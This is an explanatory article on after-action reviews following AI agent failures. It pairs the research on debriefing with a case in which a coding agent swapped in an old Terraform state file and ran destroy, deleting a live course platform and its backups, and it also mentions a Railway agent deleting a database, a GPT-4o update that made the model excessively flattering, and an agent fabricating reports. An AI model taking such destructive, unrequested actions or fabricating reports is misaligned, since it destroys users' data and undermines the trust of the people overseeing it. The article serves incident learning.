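# Debriefing after AI agent failures: what the evidence on structured reviews shows and how to apply it

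## What a debrief is and what can be reviewed when an AI agent fails

A debrief, or after-action review, is a structured, non-punitive discussion in which the people involved in a specific event work out what happened, why, and what to do differently next time. Soldiers, aircrew, clinicians and firefighters have long held debriefs, and teams that run AI agents now have reason to hold them. An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database.

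In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud on 26 February 2026. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. He stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Then he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted everything listed in the old file, including the live platform for his online courses and two and a half years of students' work. The deletion also removed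 the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) correctly identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. A team that reviewed only that mistake the next day would move the state file to shared storage and carry on. Grigorev's account gives them much more to review. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He saw the agent propose the destroy command, thought it sounded logical, and let it run. He had also never fully tested whether he could restore a backup.

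### The four elements of a debrief

People use the word "debrief" loosely, so psychologists pooling the research on debriefing had to decide which studies to count. They required four elements and excluded studies that lacked any of them.

Active self-learning means that the participants work out at least some of the lessons themselves, which excludes a session in which a coach tells them how to improve. Developmental intent means that the purpose is to get better at the work, which excludes performance appraisals and anything else meant mainly to judge. The researchers required this because people who expect punishment grow defensive and share less. The discussion must also concern specific events, so a general talk about a team's strengths and weaknesses does not count. Finally, the debrief must draw on multiple information sources, either several team members or one person plus something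 external, such as an observer or a video, so a private diary does not qualify.

Ordinary responses to an agent failure are often not debriefs. A manager who emails everyone to be careful with Terraform is giving feedback, and a meeting to decide whether the engineer keeps administrator access is an appraisal. Grigorev's published review comes closer to a debrief because he could check his recollection against Amazon's event log and its support staff's findings, although he seems to have done most of the review alone.

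Calling a session an after action review also doesn't guarantee that it follows the method. Bliss, Minnis and colleagues (2010), in *A Theoretical and Practical Evaluation of the U.S. Army's After Action Review*, observed six real reviews at the Army's National Training Center in California, each with about 25 soldiers. The facilitators (people who guide a debrief with questions and are not its subject) were well organised. But the soldiers mostly listened, deferred to rank and dwelt on personal blame, and the facilitators moved towards lecturing in response. Six sessions at one site are a small sample, but these problems appeared even though the Army invented the method and had trained these facilitators in it.

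### From the Army to the software postmortem

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the US Army's method partly to a group interview that the military historian S. L. A. Marshall devised in the Second World War. Marshall could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he gathered the participants straight after the fighting and led them through it with questions. By the end of the war, Army historians had conducted more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone.

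The Army wanted to get rid of the "performance critique", in which a senior umpire lectured a unit on its errors after a training exercise. Umpires also decided who won, by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and soldiers tended to resent and disbelieve the verdict. Better data made an alternative possible. In 1973 the Army introduced a training system in which each soldier wore a numbered helmet and carried a rifle with a telescope. To score a hit, a soldier read an opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. In early trials of this kind of training, soldiers began meeting on their own to work out what had happened.

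The after-action review, which Army researchers developed in the mid-1970s, gave those meetings a structure. The soldiers themselves discussed the sequence of events instead of a list of errors. The recorded hits provided what the Army called ground truth, which is evidence of what happened that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Bliss and colleagues date the first official rules to 1979 and list the usual questions: what was meant to happen, what did happen, why, and what to change. In the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the facilitator still begins with the plan. That order suits reviews of agent failures well, because the first thing to establish is often how what a person wanted differed from what they typed.

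Other professions adopted the method under names such as "huddle", "hot wash" and "post mortem". Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018), in *Debriefs*, describe how airlines built it into crew resource management, which trains flight crews to use all the people, information and equipment available. Hospitals borrowed from both the military and aviation. Formality varies a lot. After a patient falls, some hospital teams hold a huddle with set questions and a written report, while fire crews may just talk after each call. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), in *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, suggests that a debrief can take three minutes or less, but also asks for a formal way to change the plan afterwards.

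In software, a "postmortem" is usually a written review of an incident, with a timeline, causes and corrective actions (changes to a system, rule, tool or training). Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, credits site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, with codifying this practice. A postmortem can come out of a debrief, but one engineer can also write it alone from the logs, without anyone else helping to work out the lessons. Evidence that debriefs work therefore does not necessarily apply to postmortems.

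The method also became widespread well before there was much evidence that it worked. In *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process*, Bliss, Minnis and colleagues (2011) judged that investigations of its effectiveness were still few and anecdotal after more than 30 years of Army use. By then, researchers outside the Army had run controlled studies, mostly on students, clinicians, soldiers and aircrew.

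### The parts of a deployed agent

When an AI agent fails, part of the "team" under review is software. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose sorting the causes of an incident into three groups, following the methods that safety investigators use for human error. System factors come from how developers built the agent. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are failures during the run, when the agent misreads something or chooses badly. The groups overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, and are meant to suggest hypotheses and possible fixes.

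The table below applies a similar breakdown to Grigorev's case.

| Part | What it is | What a review of the deleted database could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the agent's text and actions | Why it proposed the destroy command as the cleaner and simpler route |
| Instructions | The system prompt (standing text that sets the agent's role and rules) and the user's task | The request to delete only the new duplicates |
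| Scaffolding | The code that feeds the model its inputs and passes its outputs to tools | Whether anything forced a pause before a destructive command |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent can operate, and what it may do there | Terraform and Amazon's command line, with the power to delete the live platform |
| Information | What the agent reads during the run | The old state file, which listed the live platform |
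| People | Those who set the task, approve steps and supervise | Why a plausible explanation was enough to let the command run |
| Transcript | The stored record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs | The step at which the agent replaced the state file, which Grigorev missed |

The transcript serves the same purpose as the Army's recorded hits. Where the system keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack this material because it can be sensitive, and they want developers and deployers to retain it for investigators. If nobody saved the transcript, reviewers have to rely on memory, and in this case the person's memory did not include the decisive step.

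Most teams cannot inspect everything in the table. A company that rents its model from a developer can change the task, the tools and the permissions, but it cannot see the training data. Even developers may struggle to find the cause of a failure. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

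The row for people is the easiest to rush. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, includes interface design among the things to investigate, since it shapes what users believe the agent can do. It also treats aviation as the standard, because investigators there look beyond the technical failure to maintenance schedules, training and communication. For Grigorev, that would mean asking how he came to see Terraform commands as something he could delegate, which he discusses in his account.

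### How an agent differs from a human team member

A pilot can learn from attending a debrief, but an AI agent may keep no memory of the event. In ordinary use, a model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change between runs, and each new session starts from whatever text the system supplies. When Grigorev asked the agent where the database was, the agent still had access to the conversation, so it could answer that the database had been deleted. A new session the next morning would not have this information unless somebody had stored it.

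A lesson therefore reaches the agent only if someone changes its instructions, its stored memory, its permissions, the tests it must pass or its training. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes several such changes at Railway, a cloud provider where an agent had deleted a customer's database. Railway changed its programming interface so that every deletion now waits 48 hours and can be undone. It also offers written guides that agents load before using the platform, and it tests its own agent continuously against real cases. The delay is the most reliable of these measures because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Stored memory is less reliable: Wu, who ran a personal-assistant agent for months and documented 22 incidents, found that old alerts left in the chat history could lead the model to fabricate reports.

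Another difference is that an agent can produce different results each time it runs the same task. A model generates text by drawing from probabilities, and a small early difference can change the course of a long task. One program in Wu's system read the model's output in groups of three lines, and it broke whenever the model left out a line. Wu concluded that instruction-following "is a distribution". A person's performance varies too, but a team can often run an agent on the same task fifty times to find out how often it fails, which nobody would do with a flight crew.

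This affects how strongly a successful rerun suggests that a fault is fixed. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row while the fault is still there is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in one run in ten, ten clean runs in a row will occur by luck about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to push that chance below 5%. A single clean run after a prompt change is therefore very weak evidence that the change worked.

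Repetition also lets a team test an explanation, whereas people in a human debrief can usually only argue about it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a procedure in which the reviewer names one step in a failed run and a better action to take there. The system restores the environment to its state just before that step, substitutes the new action, and lets the agent continue on its own. It does this several times and calculates the share of runs that succeed. The procedure requires someone to be able to restore the environment, which is easy in a test setup but was the problem with Grigorev's database.

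Finally, many copies of an agent can fail in the same way at once, because they may share the same model and an identical system prompt. Human crews share manuals and bad habits, but each crew still differs from the next. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began bringing up the same political topic in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues note that a single flaw of this kind can produce a whole class of incidents. A team reviewing one agent's failure or near miss (an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, through a safeguard or luck) should therefore ask where else the same model, prompt or tool is running. Sharing also means that one repair can protect many users, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for every customer who uses that interface.

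### Three learners

A review after an agent failure can improve the people, the organisation and the agent system, and each needs a different kind of change. Grigorev made changes to all three. In his own work, he now reads every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself. For his small organisation, he moved the state file to shared storage and set up a nightly job that restores a backup and checks that it works. In the agent system, he removed the agent's permission to execute commands or write files.

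People forget and change jobs, so a lesson that nobody records is easily lost. Wu reports that narrow technical repairs didn't last either. When a lesson only fixed the one faulty spot, the problem came back within days. Lessons lasted better once Wu turned them into general rules and then into automatic checks. In a review of 15 past incidents, the checks had prevented none of them the first time but could block 87% from happening again. These results come from one system, and its own operators classified the incidents.

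The controlled experiments on debriefing measured people, alone or in teams. Their results apply fairly directly to the engineers who supervise agents, and by analogy to the organisations around them. They cannot show that an agent system has improved, which a team has to test by running the changed agent many times and counting the failures.

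## Meta-analyses: how much debriefing improves later performance

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average. Two large meta-analyses of debriefing found that people perform better with debriefs than without them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) reported an average improvement of d = 0.67, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) reported d = 0.79.

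### What d measures

Suppose two groups of engineers handle the same simulated outage and an examiner marks them out of 100. The engineers who held a debrief after an earlier practice run average 74, and the others average 70. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual marks spread around the average, is 6 in both groups. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

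d = (74 − 70) / 6 = 0.67

Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine studies that used different units, such as exam marks and seconds. If the marks follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 means that the average engineer in the debrief group scores higher than about 75% of the engineers in the other group. The groups still overlap a lot. If one engineer is chosen at random from each, the one who debriefed scores higher about 68% of the time.

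The 2013 meta-analysis converted 0.67 into a "25% improvement", a figure that later papers repeat. The percentages in its tables all match a shift in rank, with 25% corresponding to a move from the middle of the comparison group (the 50th percentile) to the 75th. In the example above, the marks themselves rose by only 6%. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a company whose engineers hold debriefs should expect a quarter fewer incidents.

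### The 2013 meta-analysis

The definition of a debrief with four required elements comes from this meta-analysis. It included 31 studies that met the definition and measured performance, out of 1,561 references found in medical, psychology, education and business databases. It excluded "stress debriefings", which are meant to help people cope with a distressing event, and any sample with participants under 16. The 31 studies contained 46 separate samples with 2,136 participants or teams.

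Debriefs in these studies averaged about 18 minutes, with about five members per team and three sessions per participant. Longer sessions weren't associated with larger effects, although only 17 samples reported session length. Effects were also similar for medical samples (0.66) and others (0.69), and for teams (0.66) and individuals (0.71).

How researchers measured performance made a bigger difference. The average effect was 1.07 when people rated performance, whether their own or someone else's, and 0.58 when researchers used objective measures such as simulator scores. Raters may be generous if they know who held a debrief, and participants may feel they have improved after spending 18 minutes discussing their mistakes. The 0.58 figure is more useful for a team that wants to know whether its systems will run better.

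Three samples had enormous effects of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. With a d of 4.71, the average participant who debriefed would beat practically everyone in the comparison group. The meta-analysis found nothing in the methods or subject matter of these studies to explain the results. It reports all its figures with and without the three outliers but bases its conclusions mainly on the full set. Removing the outliers lowers the overall effect from 0.67 to 0.54, which is still substantial. The findings about moderators, the features of a study or debrief that go with larger or smaller effects, hold up much less well without them.

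| Feature | d, all samples (number of samples) | d, without the three outliers (number of samples) |
|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 0.67 (46) | 0.54 (43) |
| With a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| High structure | 0.69 (13) | 0.56 (11) |
| Moderate structure | 0.54 (18) | 0.54 (18) |
| No structure | 0.32 (1) | 0.32 (1) |
| With recordings or other multimedia aids | 0.66 (33) | 0.53 (31) |
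| Without them | 0.62 (6) | 0.62 (6) |
| Team debrief about the team, team performance measured | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| Team debrief about the team, individual performance measured | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
| Individual debrief about the individual | 0.71 (19) | 0.56 (18) |
| Individual debrief about the team | 0.39 (2) | 0.39 (2) |
| Simulated task | 0.70 (40) | 0.53 (37) |
| Real work | 0.56 (6) | 0.56 (6) |

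The paper's most confident practical advice is to review and measure the same unit, either the team or the individual. Team debriefs had an effect of 1.20 on team performance and only 0.41 on individual performance. But the ten samples behind the 1.20 include two of the three outliers. Without those two, the figure is 0.55 and the gap between matched and unmatched debriefs shrinks from 0.79 to 0.14, so the evidence that matching triples the benefit depends on two studies. Matching is still sensible, since discussing how a team hands over work should affect the handovers before it affects anybody's personal score.

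The evidence that facilitators make debriefs more effective is weaker still, although the difference looks just as large (a d of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without). Only two samples, with 53 participants or teams between them, had no facilitator. If a single study divided 53 people evenly into two groups and found a d of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about −0.29 to 0.79. That range includes both zero and the average for facilitated debriefs.

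"High structure" meant that a protocol specified the exact questions and procedures, and "moderate structure" meant that it set goals but left room to vary. With outliers removed, their effects are practically equal, at 0.56 and 0.54. Only one sample covered debriefs with no structure, so the meta-analysis can't show how well those work. Recordings made no clear difference in the full set, and debriefs without recordings did slightly better once outliers were removed. The meta-analysis reached no definite conclusions about facilitation, structure or recordings.

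An average can also hide variation between settings. Without the three outliers, the meta-analysis estimates that the middle 80% of true effects lie between 0.35 and 0.73, so nearly every setting would benefit. It gives no such range for the full set, but the same formula (the average plus or minus 1.28 times the standard deviation of the effects, which is 0.61 in the full set) gives −0.11 to 1.45. Whether some teams should expect no benefit from debriefing therefore depends heavily on whether the three outliers were flukes.

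### The 2021 meta-analysis and its sequel

Keiser and Arthur pooled 107 effects from 61 studies, about twice as many studies as the 2013 meta-analysis. The studies covered 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Their 0.79 combines several kinds of outcome, so it does not simply correct the earlier 0.67, which counted only performance. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for US child welfare agencies, lists the outcomes as task performance, knowledge, attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence) and processes (such as communication). Part of the increase may reflect this wider range, since people can leave a debrief more confident without being any better at the task.

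Two features, level match and objective review media, were consistently associated with larger effects. The finding on level match supports the earlier advice with a larger body of research. Objective review media are records, such as videos, that participants can consult instead of relying on memory.

Most other features mattered only in combination. The best results came from team-led debriefs that focused on the team and from self-led debriefs that used objective media. According to QIC-WD, individuals did better with an expert leader, and an objective record mattered less when an expert was present. Sessions longer than 20 minutes also helped individuals more than teams. A plausible reason is that team members can fill gaps in each other's accounts, while a person reviewing their own work needs an expert or a recording for that.

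More structure improved debriefs in the military, but in healthcare loosely and highly structured debriefs did about equally well. QIC-WD advises that structure "is not important", which leaves out the military result. These results don't show which group an engineering team resembles. Its members may be used to following runbooks (written procedures for handling faults), as soldiers follow drills, or they may be closer to clinicians who already have their own habits for discussing a case.

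A follow-up by Keiser and Arthur, *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (2022), examined the type of task under review. According to Gonzalez's *Rapid Response After-Action Review* (2023), a report on a project in a US military hospital, the main finding was that debriefing helps more after complex tasks, such as medical crises and resuscitations. In a field study of 250 surgical teams by Erez and co-authors, teams whose members had more experience of guided reviews finished operations sooner, partly because they helped each other and shared the work more. This link was also stronger for more complex operations.

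This is mildly encouraging for teams that supervise agents, because working out why an agent deleted a database is a complex task. But the people in these studies did the complex work themselves, and none of them were supervising software that had made hundreds of decisions before anyone looked.

### Where the two meta-analyses disagree

In the 2013 figures, debriefs with a facilitator appear about three times as effective as those without one, but in the 2021 results, two kinds of self-led debrief rank highest. Whether a team decides to hire a facilitator could therefore depend on which paper it read.

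The simplest explanation is that the 2013 estimate for debriefs without a facilitator, which came from two samples, was too imprecise to contradict the later meta-analysis, which included many more studies. Some of the conflict could also come from how features of a debrief combine. For example, if self-led debriefs work well for teams but badly for individuals, their average effect will look mediocre, and two samples are far too few to separate the two cases.

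Studies may also use the labels "facilitated" and "self-led" differently. The 2013 meta-analysis counted a debrief as facilitated if a knowledgeable, impartial person organised and ran it. But a team can also lead its own discussion using a list of questions written by an expert, or with an assistant who only keeps time. One researcher might call that facilitated and another self-led. This matters because the benefit could come from the list of questions, which costs almost nothing to provide.

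Gonzalez reads the 2021 meta-analysis as showing that short debriefs led by a facilitator work best in healthcare, which doesn't fit a general preference for self-led sessions.

Neither meta-analysis can show whether facilitator-led or self-led debriefs work better, because both compare results across different studies. The teams that led their own debriefs may have been more experienced or better trained in the method. Experiments that assign similar teams to different formats are better evidence. In one small randomised trial, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, teamwork improved after both formats.

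The two meta-analyses disagree less sharply about recordings. The 2013 paper found almost no difference between debriefs with and without them, while the 2021 paper found a consistent benefit from objective media. The 2013 comparison was again lopsided, with 33 samples against six, and seven more samples didn't report whether they used recordings. The categories may not match either, since the 2013 paper counted computer or audio-video feedback, while QIC-WD describes the 2021 category as including documents. The 2013 paper also suggests that debriefs in research studies may be so well run that video adds little.

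Even so, people can benefit from a debrief without a recording. *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance* (Villado and Arthur, 2013) found no significant difference between teams that had an objective record and teams that relied on memory, and both performed better than teams without a debrief. But those participants had done the task themselves and could remember some of it. An engineer who was asleep while an agent worked has no memory of the work, so the studies probably understate how much a transcript matters after an agent failure.

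### How far to trust the averages

Many of the studies in the 2013 meta-analysis were quasi-experiments, meaning that researchers compared conditions without randomly assigning people to them. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared participants only with their own earlier performance. People get better at most tasks with practice, so improvement measured this way may come from practice rather than the debrief.

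*After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) shows how large that error could be. In its experiment, students at a Chilean university repeatedly played a computer simulation of escaping from a burning building. Students who never had a debrief raised their average score from 967 to 1,293 between the second and fifth sessions. Dividing that gain by the standard deviation at the second session gives a d of about 0.62, nearly the same as the average of 0.63 that the 2013 meta-analysis found in its before-and-after samples. Without a control group, researchers could have mistaken a gain of this size for an effect of debriefing.

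In the 2013 meta-analysis, the 17 samples with a separate control group had an average effect of 0.72, so the before-and-after designs don't seem to have inflated the overall average. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Other differences between the groups could still have contributed, because researchers often had not assigned people to them at random.

Publication bias could also inflate the averages. Researchers are more likely to write up a study if the intervention worked, and journals are more likely to accept it. The 2013 meta-analysis included only two unpublished studies. Their average effect was 0.77, slightly higher than that of the published ones, but two studies are too few to show much about the unpublished studies that the search missed.

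The meta-analysis also reports how many missing samples with no effect would pull its average down. Its 46 samples average 0.67, so adding 16 with zero effect would lower the average to 0.50 (46 × 0.67 ÷ 62), and adding 108 would lower it to 0.20. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that debriefing has some benefit, but the size of that benefit is less certain. Smaller samples also tended to have larger effects, which is the pattern publication bias produces, although the correlation was weak (−0.20) and could easily be due to chance.

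A search can miss studies like *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review* (Cradick, 2014), a master's thesis. Undergraduates in psychology courses held after-action reviews in fixed groups over a semester, some in a classroom and some online. The reviews did not improve course grades or grades for group activities. Course grades were not a very sensitive measure, because they depend on many things that a group never discusses. Still, the null result comes from an ordinary setting, where nobody had designed the task so that a debrief would help.

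Most of the evidence comes from simulations and training. Forty of the 46 samples in the 2013 meta-analysis used simulations, and only six involved real work. The effect in those six was 0.56, which is somewhat reassuring. QIC-WD also notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training and calls for more research in workplaces. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser's later review of 91 studies, found that the technology was mostly used for the task participants performed.

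Research on simulation teaching, a neighbouring field, shows that an average effect may be a poor guide to a new setting. *Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students* pooled seven studies with 333 students and found an average effect of 0.84 on knowledge. Its prediction interval, which estimates where the effect would fall in a new study of a similar kind, ran from −0.36 to 2.05. Although the average was clearly positive, the next class could have learned nothing extra. Engineers reviewing an agent's failure differ more from the soldiers and nurses in the debriefing studies than one class of midwifery students does from another, so the average effects from those studies may be an even poorer guide to how much debriefing would help engineers.

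### How long the benefit lasts

Many studies tested participants soon after the debrief, but an engineer may need a lesson from an incident months later, without having faced a similar emergency in between. Psychologists call the loss of a skill during such a gap "skill decay". Debriefs could in theory slow it, because people remember things better when they have explained them in their own words and fitted them into their understanding of the task.

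The burning-building experiment tested this directly. Muñoz and colleagues randomly assigned students to a debrief or to an unrelated reading exercise after each of four practice sessions. In the ten-minute debriefs, pairs of students answered six questions about what they had intended, what had happened, what had helped or hindered, and what they would do next, while a trained assistant made sure they covered everything. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the 96 students came back and played four more rounds in a different building.

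Debriefing made no significant difference to how fast the students learned, how much they lost over the 12 weeks, or how fast they recovered. On the first test after the break, the debrief group averaged 1,301 points and the control group 1,271 (d ≈ 0.06). Yet during training, the debrief group had rated their own learning 0.78 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than the control group had. Asking participants whether they learned something may therefore be a poor way to evaluate debriefs.

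The experiment is weaker evidence about forgetting than it appears. Debriefing hadn't produced any clear advantage during training, so there was no extra learning to lose. The students as a whole also forgot little, and the drop after the break was not statistically significant. With 84 people, the estimates are rough. The difference in how much the two groups lost could plausibly have been anything from about half a standard deviation against debriefing to a quarter of one in its favour. The experiment does show that a debrief with sensible questions can fail to improve performance even in the short run, on a task where people had plenty left to learn.

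Other studies have slightly more encouraging results. Muñoz and colleagues describe a 2009 randomised trial by Morgan and colleagues in which anaesthetists practised critical cases in a realistic simulator. Those who had a debrief scored 3.5% higher when retested six to nine months later, while the control group's scores stayed the same. Participants had only one practice session, so more practice and more debriefs might have had a larger effect. In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, a randomised trial of neonatal resuscitation training, the debrief group did significantly better on non-technical skills in the first session after the intervention (p = 0.02), but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the next session (p = 0.08).

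There is little evidence that people retain what they learn in debriefs, which is one more reason to turn lessons into automatic checks, as Wu did.

### Why the averages say little about rare, severe events

In most of these studies, people performed a task, discussed it, and then performed a similar one. A severe agent incident may happen once a year and never recur in the same form, so an effect of 0.67 on the next round of a simulation is not an estimate of how many such incidents a team will avoid.

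Average performance can also improve without the worst outcomes becoming rarer. Suppose a disaster happens whenever performance falls more than three standard deviations below the original average, which on a bell curve is about 1 time in 740. If debriefs raise everyone's performance by 0.67 standard deviations and change nothing else, disasters become about 11 times rarer. But if debriefs also make performance 22% more variable, perhaps because some people become overconfident, disasters are about as common as before. The d would be about the same in both cases, because it measures the difference between averages.

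Many severe failures don't fit on such a curve. The deletion of Grigorev's database required an outdated state file, an agent with permission to destroy live systems, and a person willing to approve the command. Making an engineer somewhat better at supervising agents might have prevented the deletion, and removing the agent's permission certainly would have. Studies of human task performance measure only how much people improve, so they don't capture the effect of changes like removing a permission.

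Teams can't easily fill the gap with their own incident counts. A team that averages four severe incidents a year will have one or none in about one year out of eleven, even if its underlying rate stays the same. Whatever it introduced that year will appear to have cut incidents by at least 75%. If debriefs halved the rate, the team would need roughly 11 years of records before introducing them and 11 years after for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and few companies will run the same agent for even one year.

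In a hospital project led by Gonzalez, staff on a 40-bed ward began to hold structured debriefs after calls to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. Over about four months, safety events connected with these calls fell by 75%. The debriefs may have helped, but this result can't establish that, because the starting average was only four events a month, there was no comparison group, and staff submitted just 17 debriefs. The count also covered the hospital's other general adult wards, although the project took place on only one ward.

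Hospitals see enough severe outcomes that they can sometimes study them. The introduction to *Data-informed debriefing for cardiopulmonary arrest* cites research linking debriefs that used data from the resuscitation to better survival among children. Erez and co-authors found that surgical teams with more experience of guided reviews had fewer adverse events under some conditions. These outcomes are much closer to real harm than simulator scores are. But both findings are associations, and hospitals that make time for careful reviews may be better in other ways.

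A team that supervises agents can get useful data sooner by counting frequent events. It could plant a dangerous command in a practice run every week and record how many reviewers stop it, before and after a series of debriefs. This would test the reviewers on a task close to their real work, with enough attempts to distinguish improvement from luck.

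## Experiments on facilitators and structure

The meta-analyses did not settle whether a team needs a facilitator. Several researchers have tested this by having similar people debrief in different formats. Most found little difference between a facilitator and a good set of written questions, although many of these experiments were too small to detect a modest difference. Written questions can replace some, but not all, of a facilitator's work.

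### What a facilitator does

*Facilitating LOS Debriefings* (McDonnell, Jobe and Dismukes, 1997) is a manual for airline instructors who watch a crew fly a realistic simulated trip and then lead the debrief. The instructor begins by explaining how long the session will last, what the instructor will do, and that the crew should do most of the talking. Announcing the length stops people from keeping quiet in the hope of leaving early. After an agent failure, the facilitator should also say who will read the notes and that the meeting will not decide anyone's access or pay, since people who fear blame share less.

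The group then establishes the facts. The instructor plays a stretch of video or describes a moment in the flight and asks an open question about it. In Grigorev's case, a facilitator could have shown him the agent's proposed destroy command and asked what he had expected it to delete.

Getting crews to explain why something happened is harder, because they tend to stop at describing it. McDonnell and her co-authors recommend questions that begin with "what", "how" or "why", and warn against questions that contain their own answer. An instructor who asks whether the crew got rushed will hear little more than "yeah, we did". They also advise instructors to turn crew members' questions back to them. In one of their examples, a first officer asks whether he raised the nose too far on take-off. The instructor asks him the same question, he begins to work it out, and the captain joins in.

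The instructor can draw in a quiet member by asking how the crew performed as a whole, a question with no wrong answer. The instructor corrects errors and adds what the crew missed only after the crew has finished its own analysis. Practised crews need little help, but the instructor may have to lead passive ones step by step. The manual advises instructors to intervene only as much as the crew needs.

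The session should end with commitments. *After Action Review Best Practice* (McKeown and Huddlestone, 2011) draws on 54 interviews with people from the British, US and Canadian armies. The US and Canadian armies close each review with "The Fix", in which everyone present names a problem and says who will deal with it and whether there is time. The next review opens by checking whether the fixes were made. The British army had no such step, and several British interviewees complained that planning for the next mission began before they had absorbed the lessons of the last.

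### Asking for the reasoning behind an action

*Debriefing with Good Judgment* (Rudolph, Simon and colleagues, 2007) describes a way of asking why, called "advocacy and inquiry". The facilitator states an observation and a concern about it (the advocacy), then asks how the other person saw the situation (the inquiry). The method is based on the idea that most mistakes made sense to the person at the time, given what they assumed. If a debrief corrects the action but not the assumption, the person may make a similar mistake in the next case.

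In their example, taken from a real debrief, a trainee anaesthetist had searched the room for a bag-mask (a hand-squeezed bag that pushes air into the lungs) while a simulated patient's oxygen level was falling. The table shows three ways of raising this with him, paraphrased, and the same styles applied to an engineer in Grigorev's position.

| Style | To the anaesthetist | To the engineer |
|---|---|---|
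| Judgmental | Expresses disbelief that he took 90 seconds to notice the falling oxygen | "How could you let it run that command?" |
| Evasive | Asks what the oxygen level was when he went to look for the bag, although the instructor knows | "Can anyone think of something we might check before approving a command?" |
| Advocacy and inquiry | Tells him that he left the patient to find the bag when there may have been other ways to give oxygen, then asks how he saw the situation | "You approved the destroy command without a list of what it would delete. That worried me, because the live platform was in the same account. What did you think it would remove?" |

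The trainee answered that breathing comes before circulation, so he had needed the bag first. He had assumed that he couldn't help the patient breathe without it. The instructor could now teach him other ways of getting oxygen into a patient, whereas a scolding would probably have taught him only to search faster for the bag.

The evasive version looks kinder, but trainees can often tell that the instructor already has an answer in mind, and they may become confused or defensive. Rudolph and colleagues used this style at their own centre for years, but gave it up when they noticed they were telling trainees that mistakes were fine to discuss while avoiding any mention of them.

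The method assumes that the person meant well, so it doesn't suit deliberate negligence. It also works less well with people who have learned not to contradict their seniors. The evidence in the 2007 paper comes from experience with about 2,000 debriefings, without a comparison group. According to the paper, most medical educators could use the method competently after about two days of training, though expertise took much longer.

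Kolbe, Grande and colleagues (2022), in *Helping healthcare teams to debrief effectively*, analysed video of 50 debriefings with 114 clinicians. They coded every remark and tested which kinds of remark followed one another more often than chance would predict. They reported the results as z-scores, where anything above about 2 is conventionally significant. Debriefers tended to go from an observation to an opinion (z = 9.85) and from an opinion to an open question (z = 9.52). Participants tended to explain their thinking after an open question (z = 7.41), but not after praise without a follow-up question.

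These results are consistent with the method, but each one links only two neighbouring remarks. An open question might have worked just as well without the observation and opinion before it. The study also measured only what people said in the debrief, not how they performed afterwards.

### What instructors do in practice

Facilitators often don't do the job the manuals describe. For *Facilitating LOFT Debriefings*, Dismukes, McDonnell and Jobe recorded 36 debriefings at five US airlines in 1994 and 1995, after simulated flights of the kind described above. Instructors spoke 61% of the words with two-person crews and 49% with three-person crews, and individual instructors ranged from 17% to 87%.

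The instructors asked nearly one question a minute, but they quickly took the conversation back. In 80% of the gaps between one instructor remark and the next, a single crew member spoke once, so the pilots rarely discussed anything with each other. Many instructors either did not wait for an answer when the crew was silent or gave their own verdict before asking for the crew's. Most never explained how the session would work, and the average score for this was a little over 2 out of 7. Only about 4% of the instructors' words and 5% of the crews' were about ways to improve.

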